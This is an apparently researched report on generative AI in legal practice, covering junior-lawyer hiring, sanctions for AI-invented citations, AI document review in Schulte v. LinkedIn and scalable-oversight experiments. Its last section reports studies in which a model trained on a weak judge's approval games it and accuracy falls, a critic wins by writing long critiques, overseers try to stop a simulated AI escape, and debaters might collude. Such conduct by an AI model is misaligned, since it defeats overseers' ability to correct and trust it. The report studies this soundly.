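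The Australian firm MinterEllison cut its graduate intake from 104 to 72. Its chief people officer, Rachel Banks, said that AI was making some routine graduate work more efficient and that demand was shifting towards complex matters (Robbie, 2026, in *AI is coming for BigLaw grads*). Total graduate hiring at eight leading Australian firms fell by about 7 percent, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs*, but the other firms that made cuts blamed the economy or the changing needs of their practices.

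It's hard to know how much weight to give these explanations. A firm may blame AI because that sounds better to clients than admitting that business is slow, or it may avoid mentioning AI so that it can keep attracting good graduates. MinterEllison's statement is the clearest evidence that AI has reduced a law firm's intake, but we can't tell from it how many of the 32 places would have been cut anyway.

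Artificial Lawyer's *Broken Ladder* (2026) argues that a "junior cull" is beginning in British professional services, but its evidence comes from graduate recruitment at the big accountancy firms, not law firms.

The sharpest fall in legal hiring is among paralegals, who do routine legal work without being qualified lawyers. *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (The Global Recruiter, 2026) reports that British paralegal vacancies have fallen by more than 60 percent since 2023, while the number of solicitors has grown. Vacancies can fall much faster than employment, because an employer that stops replacing people who leave has no jobs to advertise but still has its remaining staff. AI could explain the timing of the fall, but so could a weak British job market. The fall still matters for training, because paralegal work can count towards the two years' experience that new solicitors need.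 Counts of training contracts at large firms would not include the loss of this route to qualification.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Economists have better data on young workers in general than on young lawyers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 13 percent relative to the least exposed fifth between late 2022 and July 2025. Employment among older workers in the most exposed occupations showed no such decline.

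The 13 percent figure controls for anything that affected a whole employer. A hospital group that cut young programmers and young nursing aides by the same proportion would not add to the estimate, but one that cut only the programmers would.

The method can't control for a shock that hits one occupation at many employers. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many programmers during the pandemic began to cut them at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the pattern remains when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs. A slump confined to technology is therefore unlikely to explain it, but employers could also have been correcting for overhiring in other white-collar jobs.

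Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms to compare employers that adopted generative AI with those that did not. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Within six quarters of the start of 2023, junior employment at adopters had fallen by nearly 8 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment had not fallen. Junior employment fell mainly because adopters hired fewer junior workers.

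A shrinking training pipeline would produce that pattern, but firms that advertise for AI specialists differ from other firms and may have been reorganising for other reasons. The definition would also miss a law firm that only bought an AI subscription for its associates.

Neither study gives a separate estimate for lawyers. The payroll study's youngest group can't contain many American lawyers, because most people are at least 25 by the time they finish four years of college and three of law school. It is more likely to include paralegals. Repeating the comparison for lawyers aged 26 to 30 would give the profession much better evidence about its own pipeline of junior lawyers, if the payroll records contain enough of them.

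### What lawyers expect to happen

Lawyers are more pessimistic than the hiring data would suggest. LexisNexis' *The mentorship gap* reports a survey of 873 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland from December 2025 and January 2026. Seventy-two percent were concerned that juniors who use AI will struggle to develop legal reasoning and argumentation, and 69 percent worried that new lawyers lack the skills to verify answers and check sources. Only 2 percent thought AI mainly strengthens learning.

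LexisNexis has a commercial interest in concerns about source-checking, because it sells Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool that links its answers to sources, and the report recommends the tool as part of the solution. The figures may still be right, but they depend on how the questions were worded, and LexisNexis didn't publish the questions. The report first describes the 72 percent as people concerned about what will happen to juniors who use AI, and later as people naming the biggest skills gap among juniors. These are different questions, because a lawyer could think that juniors reason poorly without blaming AI, and the new lawyers in the 2019 focus groups might have agreed.

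Fifty-one percent of associates worried about relying on AI too much, compared with 45 percent of leaders. But a few of the lawyers LexisNexis quotes are less worried. Alessandro Galtieri, deputy general counsel at Colt Technology Services, thinks using AI to draft or mark up contracts will do juniors little harm because the work is "often just drudgery."

The Positive Group, a consultancy, worked with researchers from institutions including Harvard Business School to interview 16 senior decision-makers, such as managing partners and chief AI officers. According to Solicitors Journal's *New study warns of talent crisis*, they warn of a "capabilities gap" and of juniors accepting AI drafts without examining them, and they recommend that firms train juniors to question AI's logic. Sixteen interviews can show what leaders worry about and why, but not how common the problem is. Many of these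 leaders will also know about the problem second-hand, because they are far removed from junior work.

Experts can expect harm that measurements don't find. The Minnesota law professors formally predicted that students who used AI would do worse once they lost it, but the students did better. Senior lawyers also tend to credit their success to the way they were trained, though they can't know how they would have turned out with different training. Their opinions are a good reason to test juniors' reasoning, and they affect what firms do whether or not they are correct.

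### What firms are doing instead

Firms have put more effort into teaching juniors to use AI than into replacing the practice AI removes. Ropes & Gray gives juniors 400 hours to learn AI (LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI*, 2026), which would be a fifth of a 2,000-hour working year. Morrison Foerster plans to have two first-year law students build AI tools with its innovation team in summer 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *MoFo Prepares Future Attys With New AI Summer Program*, 2026). Both programs could produce lawyers who know where AI tends to fail, but they may not teach them enough law to notice when it has.

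Checking exercises come closer to the skill that supervision needs. In the LexisNexis survey, 52 percent of lawyers supported having juniors check AI output against authoritative sources. This would be easy to organise, and a firm could plant errors and count how many each junior finds. It works best for errors that juniors can find by checking a source, such as a misquoted statute. Missing arguments are harder to catch, because no source lists the arguments a memo should contain.

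Some firms expect juniors to do demanding work sooner. Emma Danks of Taylor Wessing told LexisNexis that this speeds up juniors' development but requires firms to be deliberate about building their judgment. Tony Randle of Shoosmiths says the firm designs its AI tools to show the reasoning behind their output, and expects juniors to become proficient faster as a result. The other common proposal is to have juniors practice on simulated cases and negotiations.

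No law firm appears to have published a comparison of juniors who went through any of these programmes with similar juniors who didn't. The medical evidence for simulation is encouraging, but it concerns specific skills with a clear standard of success. A firm could make the comparison by giving half its new associates the programme this year and the other half next year, and testing both groups in between.

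Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, suggested in a speech that parts of legal training where people must research, draft and reason for themselves should be protected (Hilborne, 2026, *Sales: Train lawyers of future without AI so they can supervise it*). He predicts that firms will need fewer lawyers overall but may have to invest much more in a small "expert cadre" able to supervise AI.

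If he is right, a fall in hiring wouldn't by itself reduce the profession's ability to oversee AI. A firm that cut its intake by 30 percent and doubled the time partners spent teaching each recruit might end up with better supervisors. But it would have to choose those recruits early, probably before anyone could tell which juniors had the best judgment, and stop rivals from hiring them away.

### How to detect a weaker cohort

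To find out whether today's juniors are learning less, firms would need to test how well lawyers who started in different years work without AI at the same point in their careers. American associates who started in autumn 2022 now have about four years' experience. If firms tested them now and tested those who started in autumn 2025 at the same stage, they could have an answer in 2029.

The tests should cover both drafting and checking, and the same graders should mark both groups' papers together without knowing which group wrote them. The comparison would still probably understate any loss, because the first group has also had AI for most of its career. It is already too late to test fourth-year associates who trained entirely without generative AI.

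Few firms could do this alone. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 250 lawyers in each group. A firm with 100 recruits a year could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and by the fourth year many of those recruits will have left.

Smaller intakes can also hide a decline in training. MinterEllison cut its intake from 104 to 72. If a firm made that cut by dropping exactly the 32 weakest candidates, the average ability of its recruits would rise by about half a standard deviation before any training. Real selection is much less accurate, so the gain would be smaller, but it could still offset a loss of training. To detect that loss, firms would need to keep recruits' scores from before they started work and compare people who began at a similar level.

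Existing records come too early or too late to show whether automation is eroding lawyers' ability to supervise AI. Qualifying exams mostly test people before they have had much chance to learn from practice. If someone who started in 2025 begins supervising AI in 2033, negligence claims over their work might not arrive until the late 2030s. Even then, insurers could connect a claim to training only if they had recorded who checked the work, how that person trained, and whether AI wrote the draft.

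## Court records of how lawyers supervise AI

Lawyers had to supervise other people's work long before AI, and when they fail, judges often say so in public decisions. These decisions show how lawyers supervise when they have real deadlines and clients, which experiments on students can't show, but they cover only the failures that somebody noticed.

### What the rules require

Most American states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's model rules. Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. Rule 5.1 covers supervising other lawyers. Washington Courts' *RPC 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers, and Supervisory Lawyers*, one state's version, requires partners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules. It also requires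 a lawyer who directly supervises another to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer complies.

Rule 5.3 covers help from people who aren't lawyers, such as paralegals. According to the American Bar Association's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022), a partner or supervising lawyer is responsible for a paralegal's misconduct if the lawyer ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage but took no reasonable action.

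Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, which many state courts follow, a lawyer who signs a filing also certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the law supports their argument. Rule 26(g) requires a similar certification from a lawyer who responds to a request for documents.

In 2024 the bar association applied the existing duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the association tells managers in the opinion to set clear policies on how their firm may use AI. The amount of checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, and the opinion doesn't quantify it.

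None of this requires a firm to produce new supervisors. A firm could hire no juniors for ten years without breaking a rule, as long as its remaining lawyers could do the work. Rule 5.1 gives partners some reason to train the juniors they have, but a partner can also comply by giving the difficult work to someone senior. A comment added to Rule 1.1 in 2012 tells lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Cline argues that this comment makes the problem worse by creating a duty to adopt AI, but a lawyer could follow it and still decide not to use AI.

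### Cases that don't exist

The best-known failures began with *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023 two lawyers filed a brief in Manhattan that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and they kept defending the cases after the other side reported that it couldn't find them. Judge P. Kevin Castel found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that appeals courts now quote to lawyers his line that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

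Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has been collecting such decisions since April 2025. He had 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count has fallen in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

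AI's record on citations has been less steady than that suggests. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. About 25 percent of the citations from early models were to cases that didn't exist or had a different name. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 model, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. They didn't test newer models, which could still explain this year's fall. The later models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so a lower error rate doesn't necessarily leave less to check.

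Most people in Charlotin's database had no lawyer. In Vaquill AI's October count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

### Who failed to check

The people representing themselves are the novices. According to Liu and colleagues, they often don't know that AI can invent a case, and they don't subscribe to the databases where lawyers would look up cases. Lack of knowledge is a fair explanation for many of their mistakes, but a much less convincing one for the lawyers' mistakes.

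A senior prosecutor in England cited an imaginary case to the High Court, the press reported in November 2026. Two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A senior prosecutor would know how to look up a precedent.

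The most detailed recent record of a supervising partner comes from Delaware, where a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger signed a brief in January 2026 that contained made-up quotations and legal claims. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool he used. He had assigned the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal.

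Five days later the other side pointed out the errors. The firm filed a corrected brief the next day, but mostly just removed the quotation marks. It still cited one case for a claim about the financial interests of company directors and other fiduciaries, although the case was about someone using company money for personal benefit. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, ordered the partner and the firm to explain themselves. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, wrote that a lawyer can't meet the duty to check by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program." In November she fined the partner $2,500 for lack of care but didn't penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

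Checking can also fail when several lawyers share a brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a federal case, also in Delaware, in which a judge found that three attorneys broke conduct rules with one filing that cited invented authorities. Two received $3,000 sanctions. The third was local counsel, a lawyer who handles a case in the local court alongside lawyers from elsewhere. He had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility, and the judge did not fine him. Having more lawyers on a brief adds no supervision if each assumes that another has read the cases.

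Lawyers for the insurer State Farm made a different mistake, and eight of their filings contained invented authorities. Brinsa reports in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that the lawyer who had used the AI wrongly believed that it was connected to the firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and that it checked its own citations. She may have been able to check a citation herself but thought the software had already done it.

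### Too little skill or too little effort?

Hicks, who writes for the non-profit Free Law Project, sorts AI's legal mistakes by what it takes to catch them. The last column of this table is an addition to her list.

| Mistake | What catches it | How much legal training that takes |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A free online lookup | Almost none |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | A careful read of the case | Some, more if the point is technical |
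| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a database that tracks how later courts treated each case | Little, if the lawyer has access to one |
| The brief concedes too much or drops a good argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | A lot |

Invented cases belong in the first row, so they are poor evidence that lawyers lack the expertise to supervise AI. Looking up the citations in a brief with 30 of them might take half an hour, and a first-year associate or a paralegal could do it. Lawyers who explain themselves to judges often blame a lack of time, according to Liu and colleagues. Some lawyers cite invented cases again after being warned. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an attorney who promised the Alabama Supreme Court that he would stop, then filed more bad citations.

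These failures look more like automation bias, or plain haste, than deskilling. The senior lawyers involved did most of their learning before generative AI existed, so AI can't have deprived them of that training. If anything, their cases suggest we can't assume that traditionally trained experts will check AI output properly.

Still, skill and effort are hard to separate completely. Reading 30 cases at ten minutes each takes five hours. A specialist who already knows 25 of them needs less than an hour, and might also be suspicious of a leading case she had never heard of. Expertise makes checking faster, so a less expert profession would probably do less of it even if its members were just as conscientious.

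The size of a penalty is a poor measure of how bad the supervision was. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 among American cases in which a lawyer had to pay something, but that figure includes both fines and the other side's legal fees. Judges seem to care a lot about what lawyers do once someone has caught the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June 2026, another appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and said the penalty might have been lighter if they had admitted using AI when they corrected their brief.

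Proposed new rules also mostly aim to increase lawyers' effort. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the State Bar of California wants lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing vouch for its citations, quotations and descriptions of past rulings. Such rules may well make lawyers look up the cases they cite, but they do nothing to ensure that whoever reads a case understands it.

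### Mistakes that never reach a judge

An error enters Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, only if somebody notices it, a judge addresses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. Charlotin says he doesn't track fake citations beyond those cases. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the count can't be turned into an error rate.

Court records are more likely to capture crude errors than subtle ones. Opposing lawyers know something is wrong as soon as they can't find a cited case. To notice that a real case is slightly misdescribed, they have to read it, and even then they may put the error down to aggressive advocacy. If a brief leaves out its best argument, the other side benefits from keeping quiet. Research by the legal AI company Harvey, which Hicks cites, found that even the strongest models sometimes made unnecessary concessions or dropped strong arguments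 from earlier filings. Catching these mistakes takes more expertise than catching anything in *Mata*, but a lawyer who missed them would probably never appear in a list of sanctions.

This could make the recent fall in recorded cases misleading. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 invented cases and 1,000 subtler errors in one year, and judges mention 50 percent of the invented cases and 5 percent of the subtler errors in writing. The database grows by 550. The next year, better AI cuts the invented cases to 600, but lawyers use it more and file 3,000 subtler errors. The database grows by only 450, though total errors have risen from 2,000 to 3,600. There are signs of such a shift. A federal appeals court wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

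Automated checking may expose more of these errors. Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in excerpts from old briefs and had AI systems look for them. The best system, which used GPT-5 and could search legal databases, found 84 percent of the bad citations. It found 95 percent of altered quotations but only 53 percent of wrong page references. Its overall scores imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so someone would still have to read the cases it flagged. Newer models might do better.

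The system also found mistakes in real briefs from before ChatGPT. Lawyers misdescribed cases long before AI, but nobody counted how often. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether AI has made the typical brief less accurate or just given judges a new reason to check briefs for errors.

Litigation is also the part of legal work where outsiders are most likely to catch errors, because opposing lawyers are paid to find them. Contracts and client memos have no such reader, so if supervision of AI is getting worse in that work, court records will not show it for years.

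### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

Court filings are short enough for one person to check every line. American courts have accepted much lighter supervision in document review, where there is too much text for one person to check this way.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accused LinkedIn of monopolising professional social networking. LinkedIn proposed to narrow its files with 25 sets of search terms, which left 204,444 documents, and then let Relativity's generative AI tool decide which were responsive. Under this plan, the lawyers would not first train the tool on examples of their own decisions. People would check samples of the documents in each of the AI's categories. Nobody would read the rest to see whether they were responsive, though a separate check for privileged documents might follow.

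The subscribers objected to the search terms and wanted the AI to read all the files of 19 employees. They also asked for figures on the review, including its error rate, its elusion estimate (the share of responsive documents among those it rejected) and the number of people checking it. In an order signed on 30 June 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all these requests. The parties had agreed to disclose whether they used technology-assisted review, and LinkedIn had done so. To get more, the subscribers had to show a "specific deficiency" in what LinkedIn handed over, and the sheer number of documents did not qualify as one.

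*Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) calls this order the first from a federal court to accept generative AI making the final decision on whether documents are responsive. But the subscribers never challenged that part of the plan, so the judge didn't have to rule on it. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) stresses that she neither endorsed AI nor gave it extra scrutiny. Her order doesn't bind other courts.

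Andrew Peck has a particular interest in the comparison with older software because, as a judge in New York, he wrote the first decision approving it. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), he accepted technology-assisted review for suitable cases with very many documents, provided the lawyers used a reasonable process with quality control. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes attorneys as central to review with the older software, because they trained it and then decided on the documents it put forward.

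The change since 2012 is easy to exaggerate. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that parties have long left documents unread because software predicted that they were irrelevant. But lawyers no longer need to label examples. They now apply their understanding of the case by writing instructions, which one or two people can do, and by checking samples afterwards. As a result, even fewer people practise deciding which documents are responsive.

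### Reading everything or checking samples

At 40 documents an hour, reading all 204,444 would take more than 5,000 hours. Reading a sample takes a few days, so a firm can assign it to its best lawyer instead of whoever is available. The sample also includes both accepted and rejected documents, which avoids the gap in the standard check that failed in the Redgrave study.

A sample gives a good estimate of how often the AI is wrong, but it is very unlikely to include any particular document the AI wrongly rejected. Suppose LinkedIn's AI rejects 160,000 documents, and a lawyer reads 500 of them and finds five that are responsive. The best estimate is that the AI missed about 1,600 (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 500 to 3,700). If one of those is the email that would decide the case, there is about a 1 in 320 chance that the lawyer's sample included it. Human readers miss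 important emails too, and may miss more of them. But when people read every document, a reviewer who notices something odd can ask a colleague about it, whereas with sampling, usually nobody has opened the document.

Lawyers who move from reading documents to sampling them also need different skills. A litigator might judge documents very well and still not know whether a sample of 500 documents is large enough. Rule 26(g) has only ever required a reasonable inquiry, not a reading of every document. ComplexDiscovery argues that this now means writing good instructions, sampling properly and recording the results, and that lawyers who can't explain those choices will struggle to defend their signature.

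Judges require a lawyer to personally vouch for every citation in a brief, even though the other side can look up each one for free. In document review, they accept checks on a sample, even though the other side can't see what the AI rejected. This is mostly because 30 citations are much cheaper to check than 204,444 documents. But it means that lawyers check the smallest share of the AI's work in document review, where outsiders are also least able to check the lawyers. ComplexDiscovery suggests that a party could look for missing email threads or compare the documents with other sources, but a review can miss many documents without leaving such an obvious gap.

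Judges can order more disclosure. Two days after the LinkedIn order was signed, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the documents its reviewers had marked as not responsive when training their software. Berman and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission had objected to the range of documents Uber was producing. Parties can also agree on disclosure in advance, and WilmerHale advises those who want accuracy figures to write them into the agreement before they exchange documents.

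Even an agreed error rate depends on who judged the sample. The LinkedIn subscribers asked how many people were checking the AI, but not how experienced those people were. The judge ruled that the subscribers weren't entitled to know the number.

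## Experiments on supervising AI that outperforms its supervisor

If the profession ends up with fewer lawyers who can tell when AI is wrong, better methods of supervision might make up for some of the loss. AI researchers started working on such methods before ChatGPT, because they expected AI to outperform the people who check it. A lawyer who has to approve an AI memo on shipping law without ever having studied the subject already has a small version of that problem.

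### Consultancy, debate and critique

Suppose a client's cargo arrived damaged fourteen months ago. An AI system tells a partner who doesn't know shipping law that the client can't sue, because the one-year time limit has passed.

In consultancy, the partner questions that AI and then decides whether to believe it. Researchers usually test this by assigning the AI an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the AI defends the answer it chose, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

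In debate, a second AI argues that the client can sue. The two AIs respond to each other for a few rounds, and then the partner decides which is right. The second AI might point to a letter in which the shipowner agreed to extend the deadline, which the partner wouldn't have known to look for. "AI Safety via Debate" proposed the method in 2018 in the hope that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that both sides would do best by telling the truth.

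In critique, an AI critic reads the first answer and either reports a problem or agrees with it. The partner then reads both.

| Method | Who looks for the flaw | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | The judge | Ask the right questions and notice a bad reply |
| Debate | An AI arguing the other side | Decide which argument is better |
| Critique | An AI critic | Check whether the reported problem is real |

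These methods are attractive because they might let someone with little expertise do the judging. But experts usually still write the standard for a good answer, label examples so that researchers can measure how often the judge is right, and audit samples of the decisions once a method is in use.

### Debates with human judges

In the first experiments, in 2022, short debates between people about hard reading-comprehension questions didn't make human judges significantly more accurate, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, debates did help human judges who couldn't see the passage, but only when the debaters were skilled people; GPT-4 wasn't good enough. By 2024, another team had got good results with AI debaters.

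The judges in the later experiments gained partly because the debaters quoted a text that the judges couldn't see. That is the position of a partner who hasn't read a 200-page contract, but not of one who has read it and doesn't know the law. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations on nine sets of questions, with weaker AI models standing in for human judges. Debate beat ordinary consultancy throughout, but it clearly helped more than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. In open consultancy, the AI convinced the judge as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

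Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online and asked them about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or a consultancy involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, the share changed little, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

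The title is stronger than these numbers justify. The percentages correspond to 53 correct answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy, and chance could explain a difference of that size. With 92 people, the true rate after debate could be between about 47 and 67 percent, so it may be no better than a coin toss. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve.

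Combining several judges' votes, weighted by each judge's confidence, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3 percent. Of the most confident 28 percent of judgments, 75 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent of all judgments in the same pool. A firm could let non-experts settle the cases they feel sure about and send the rest to a specialist, but on these figures the non-experts would still get a quarter of their cases wrong.

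### People who check and still defer

In the experiments most relevant to law, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025, *Confirmation bias*) gave people without specialist training questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was correct most of the time but not always. It was right on three-quarters of the questions.

In the first experiment, 192 people questioned the AI in a chat window. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, still below the AI's 75 percent. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions the AI had got wrong, which are the ones a supervisor needs to catch.

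The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online, or about 16 hours per person in total. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have been right 75 percent of the time.

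The research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A search may also find the general rule that the AI applied but not the exception it missed, which would reassure even an open-minded beginner. Experts had verified the correct answers beforehand, so the researchers could tell when the AI had misled someone. In the Redgrave study, nobody could tell whether the AI had misled the expert who changed his decisions after reading its reasons.

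An earlier experiment was more encouraging because people and AI together outperformed either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found signs that, on factual questions, people answered for themselves when they already knew the answer and deferred to the AI when they didn't. This strategy works only as long as people know things the AI doesn't, so its advantage shrinks as AI improves.

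These experiments used models from 2023. Today's models would get more of the questions right, so a person who deferred to them would be wrong less often but would still catch none of their mistakes.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use weaker AI models in their place. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) did this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. A stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of that model critiqued it, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct.

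The experiment covered five pairs of models. In three, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference. Where the critic helped, the judge approved fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested what the critic said instead of repeating it. In one of the pairs that failed, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct decisions without a critic but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, a drop that closely resembles automation bias in a machine.

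Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. If the same holds for legal work, a firm could get most of the value of a debate by asking a second AI for one critique. But a judge can test an objection to a computer program by working through an example, whereas a lawyer testing the objection that a legal exception applies has to read and understand the cases on it. Five pairs of models are also a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to tasks without a mechanical test.

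### A widening gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well oversight works as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. AI models played every role in four games. One was debate, and in the others the overseer had to identify a liar in the party game Mafia, find a hidden flaw in a program, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis.

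The researchers rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. With a gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, the chance was 51.7 percent in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent with hidden flaws and 9.4 percent in the escape game. It was lower still for stronger systems.

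A chain fails if any link fails. If each of five links works 90 percent of the time, the whole chain works only 59 percent of the time. Using one link avoids this, but then the weak overseer has to judge the strongest system directly.

Debate did best partly because judges with more general ability were better at finding the truth, while more capable debaters were no better at deceiving them (at least on the main set of questions). If that carries over to people, debate would work well with a capable judge, but it wouldn't make a weak judge as good as a strong one. However, the study didn't involve people, and a language model's general ability isn't the same as legal training. The games also depended on the debaters opposing each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge.

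A weak judge can also make the AI worse if developers train the AI on the judge's approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker judge model as the reward. The model's approval rating kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, compared with 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent when an answer key replaced the judge.

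In early runs, the critic also learned that long critiques impressed the judge, and it started winning almost every time, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. They could spot both problems because every question had a known answer. A law firm that trained an AI on its partners' approval might see approval rise without being able to tell whether the work had improved.

### Errors that AI critics miss

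Researchers have tested AI critics on scientific papers, which, like legal memos, make long arguments from sources. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Using several critics therefore helps a lot with errors in the text but may help less with omissions. That would be a serious gap in law, where missing arguments are hard to catch. But seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and Litvak didn't count false alarms, which take expertise to dismiss.

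In the 2026 study *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. When only the AI reviewers raised a point, it was correct 81.8 percent of the time. Three AI reviewers together criticised 83 percent of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46 percent of the panel's specific criticisms. The AI reviewers also repeated one another far more than the human reviewers did, so a third AI reviewer adds less than a third human reviewer would.

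### Grading legal answers with AI

An AI grader can supervise far more legal work than a lawyer can read, if its grades are right. But lawyers themselves disagree about grades. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of research on grading written legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each script. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale that goes up to 18.

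AI graders do best with a rubric, a list of criteria that an expert has written for the specific question. On four American law school exams, GPT-5's marks correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it didn't (1 would mean the two sets of marks rose and fell exactly together). Without any guidance specific to the question, some models' marks for German criminal law papers had almost no relation to the human ones. The rubric contains the expert's knowledge and takes time to write. For one Chinese set of practical legal tasks, each task and its rubric took about three hours of an expert's time.

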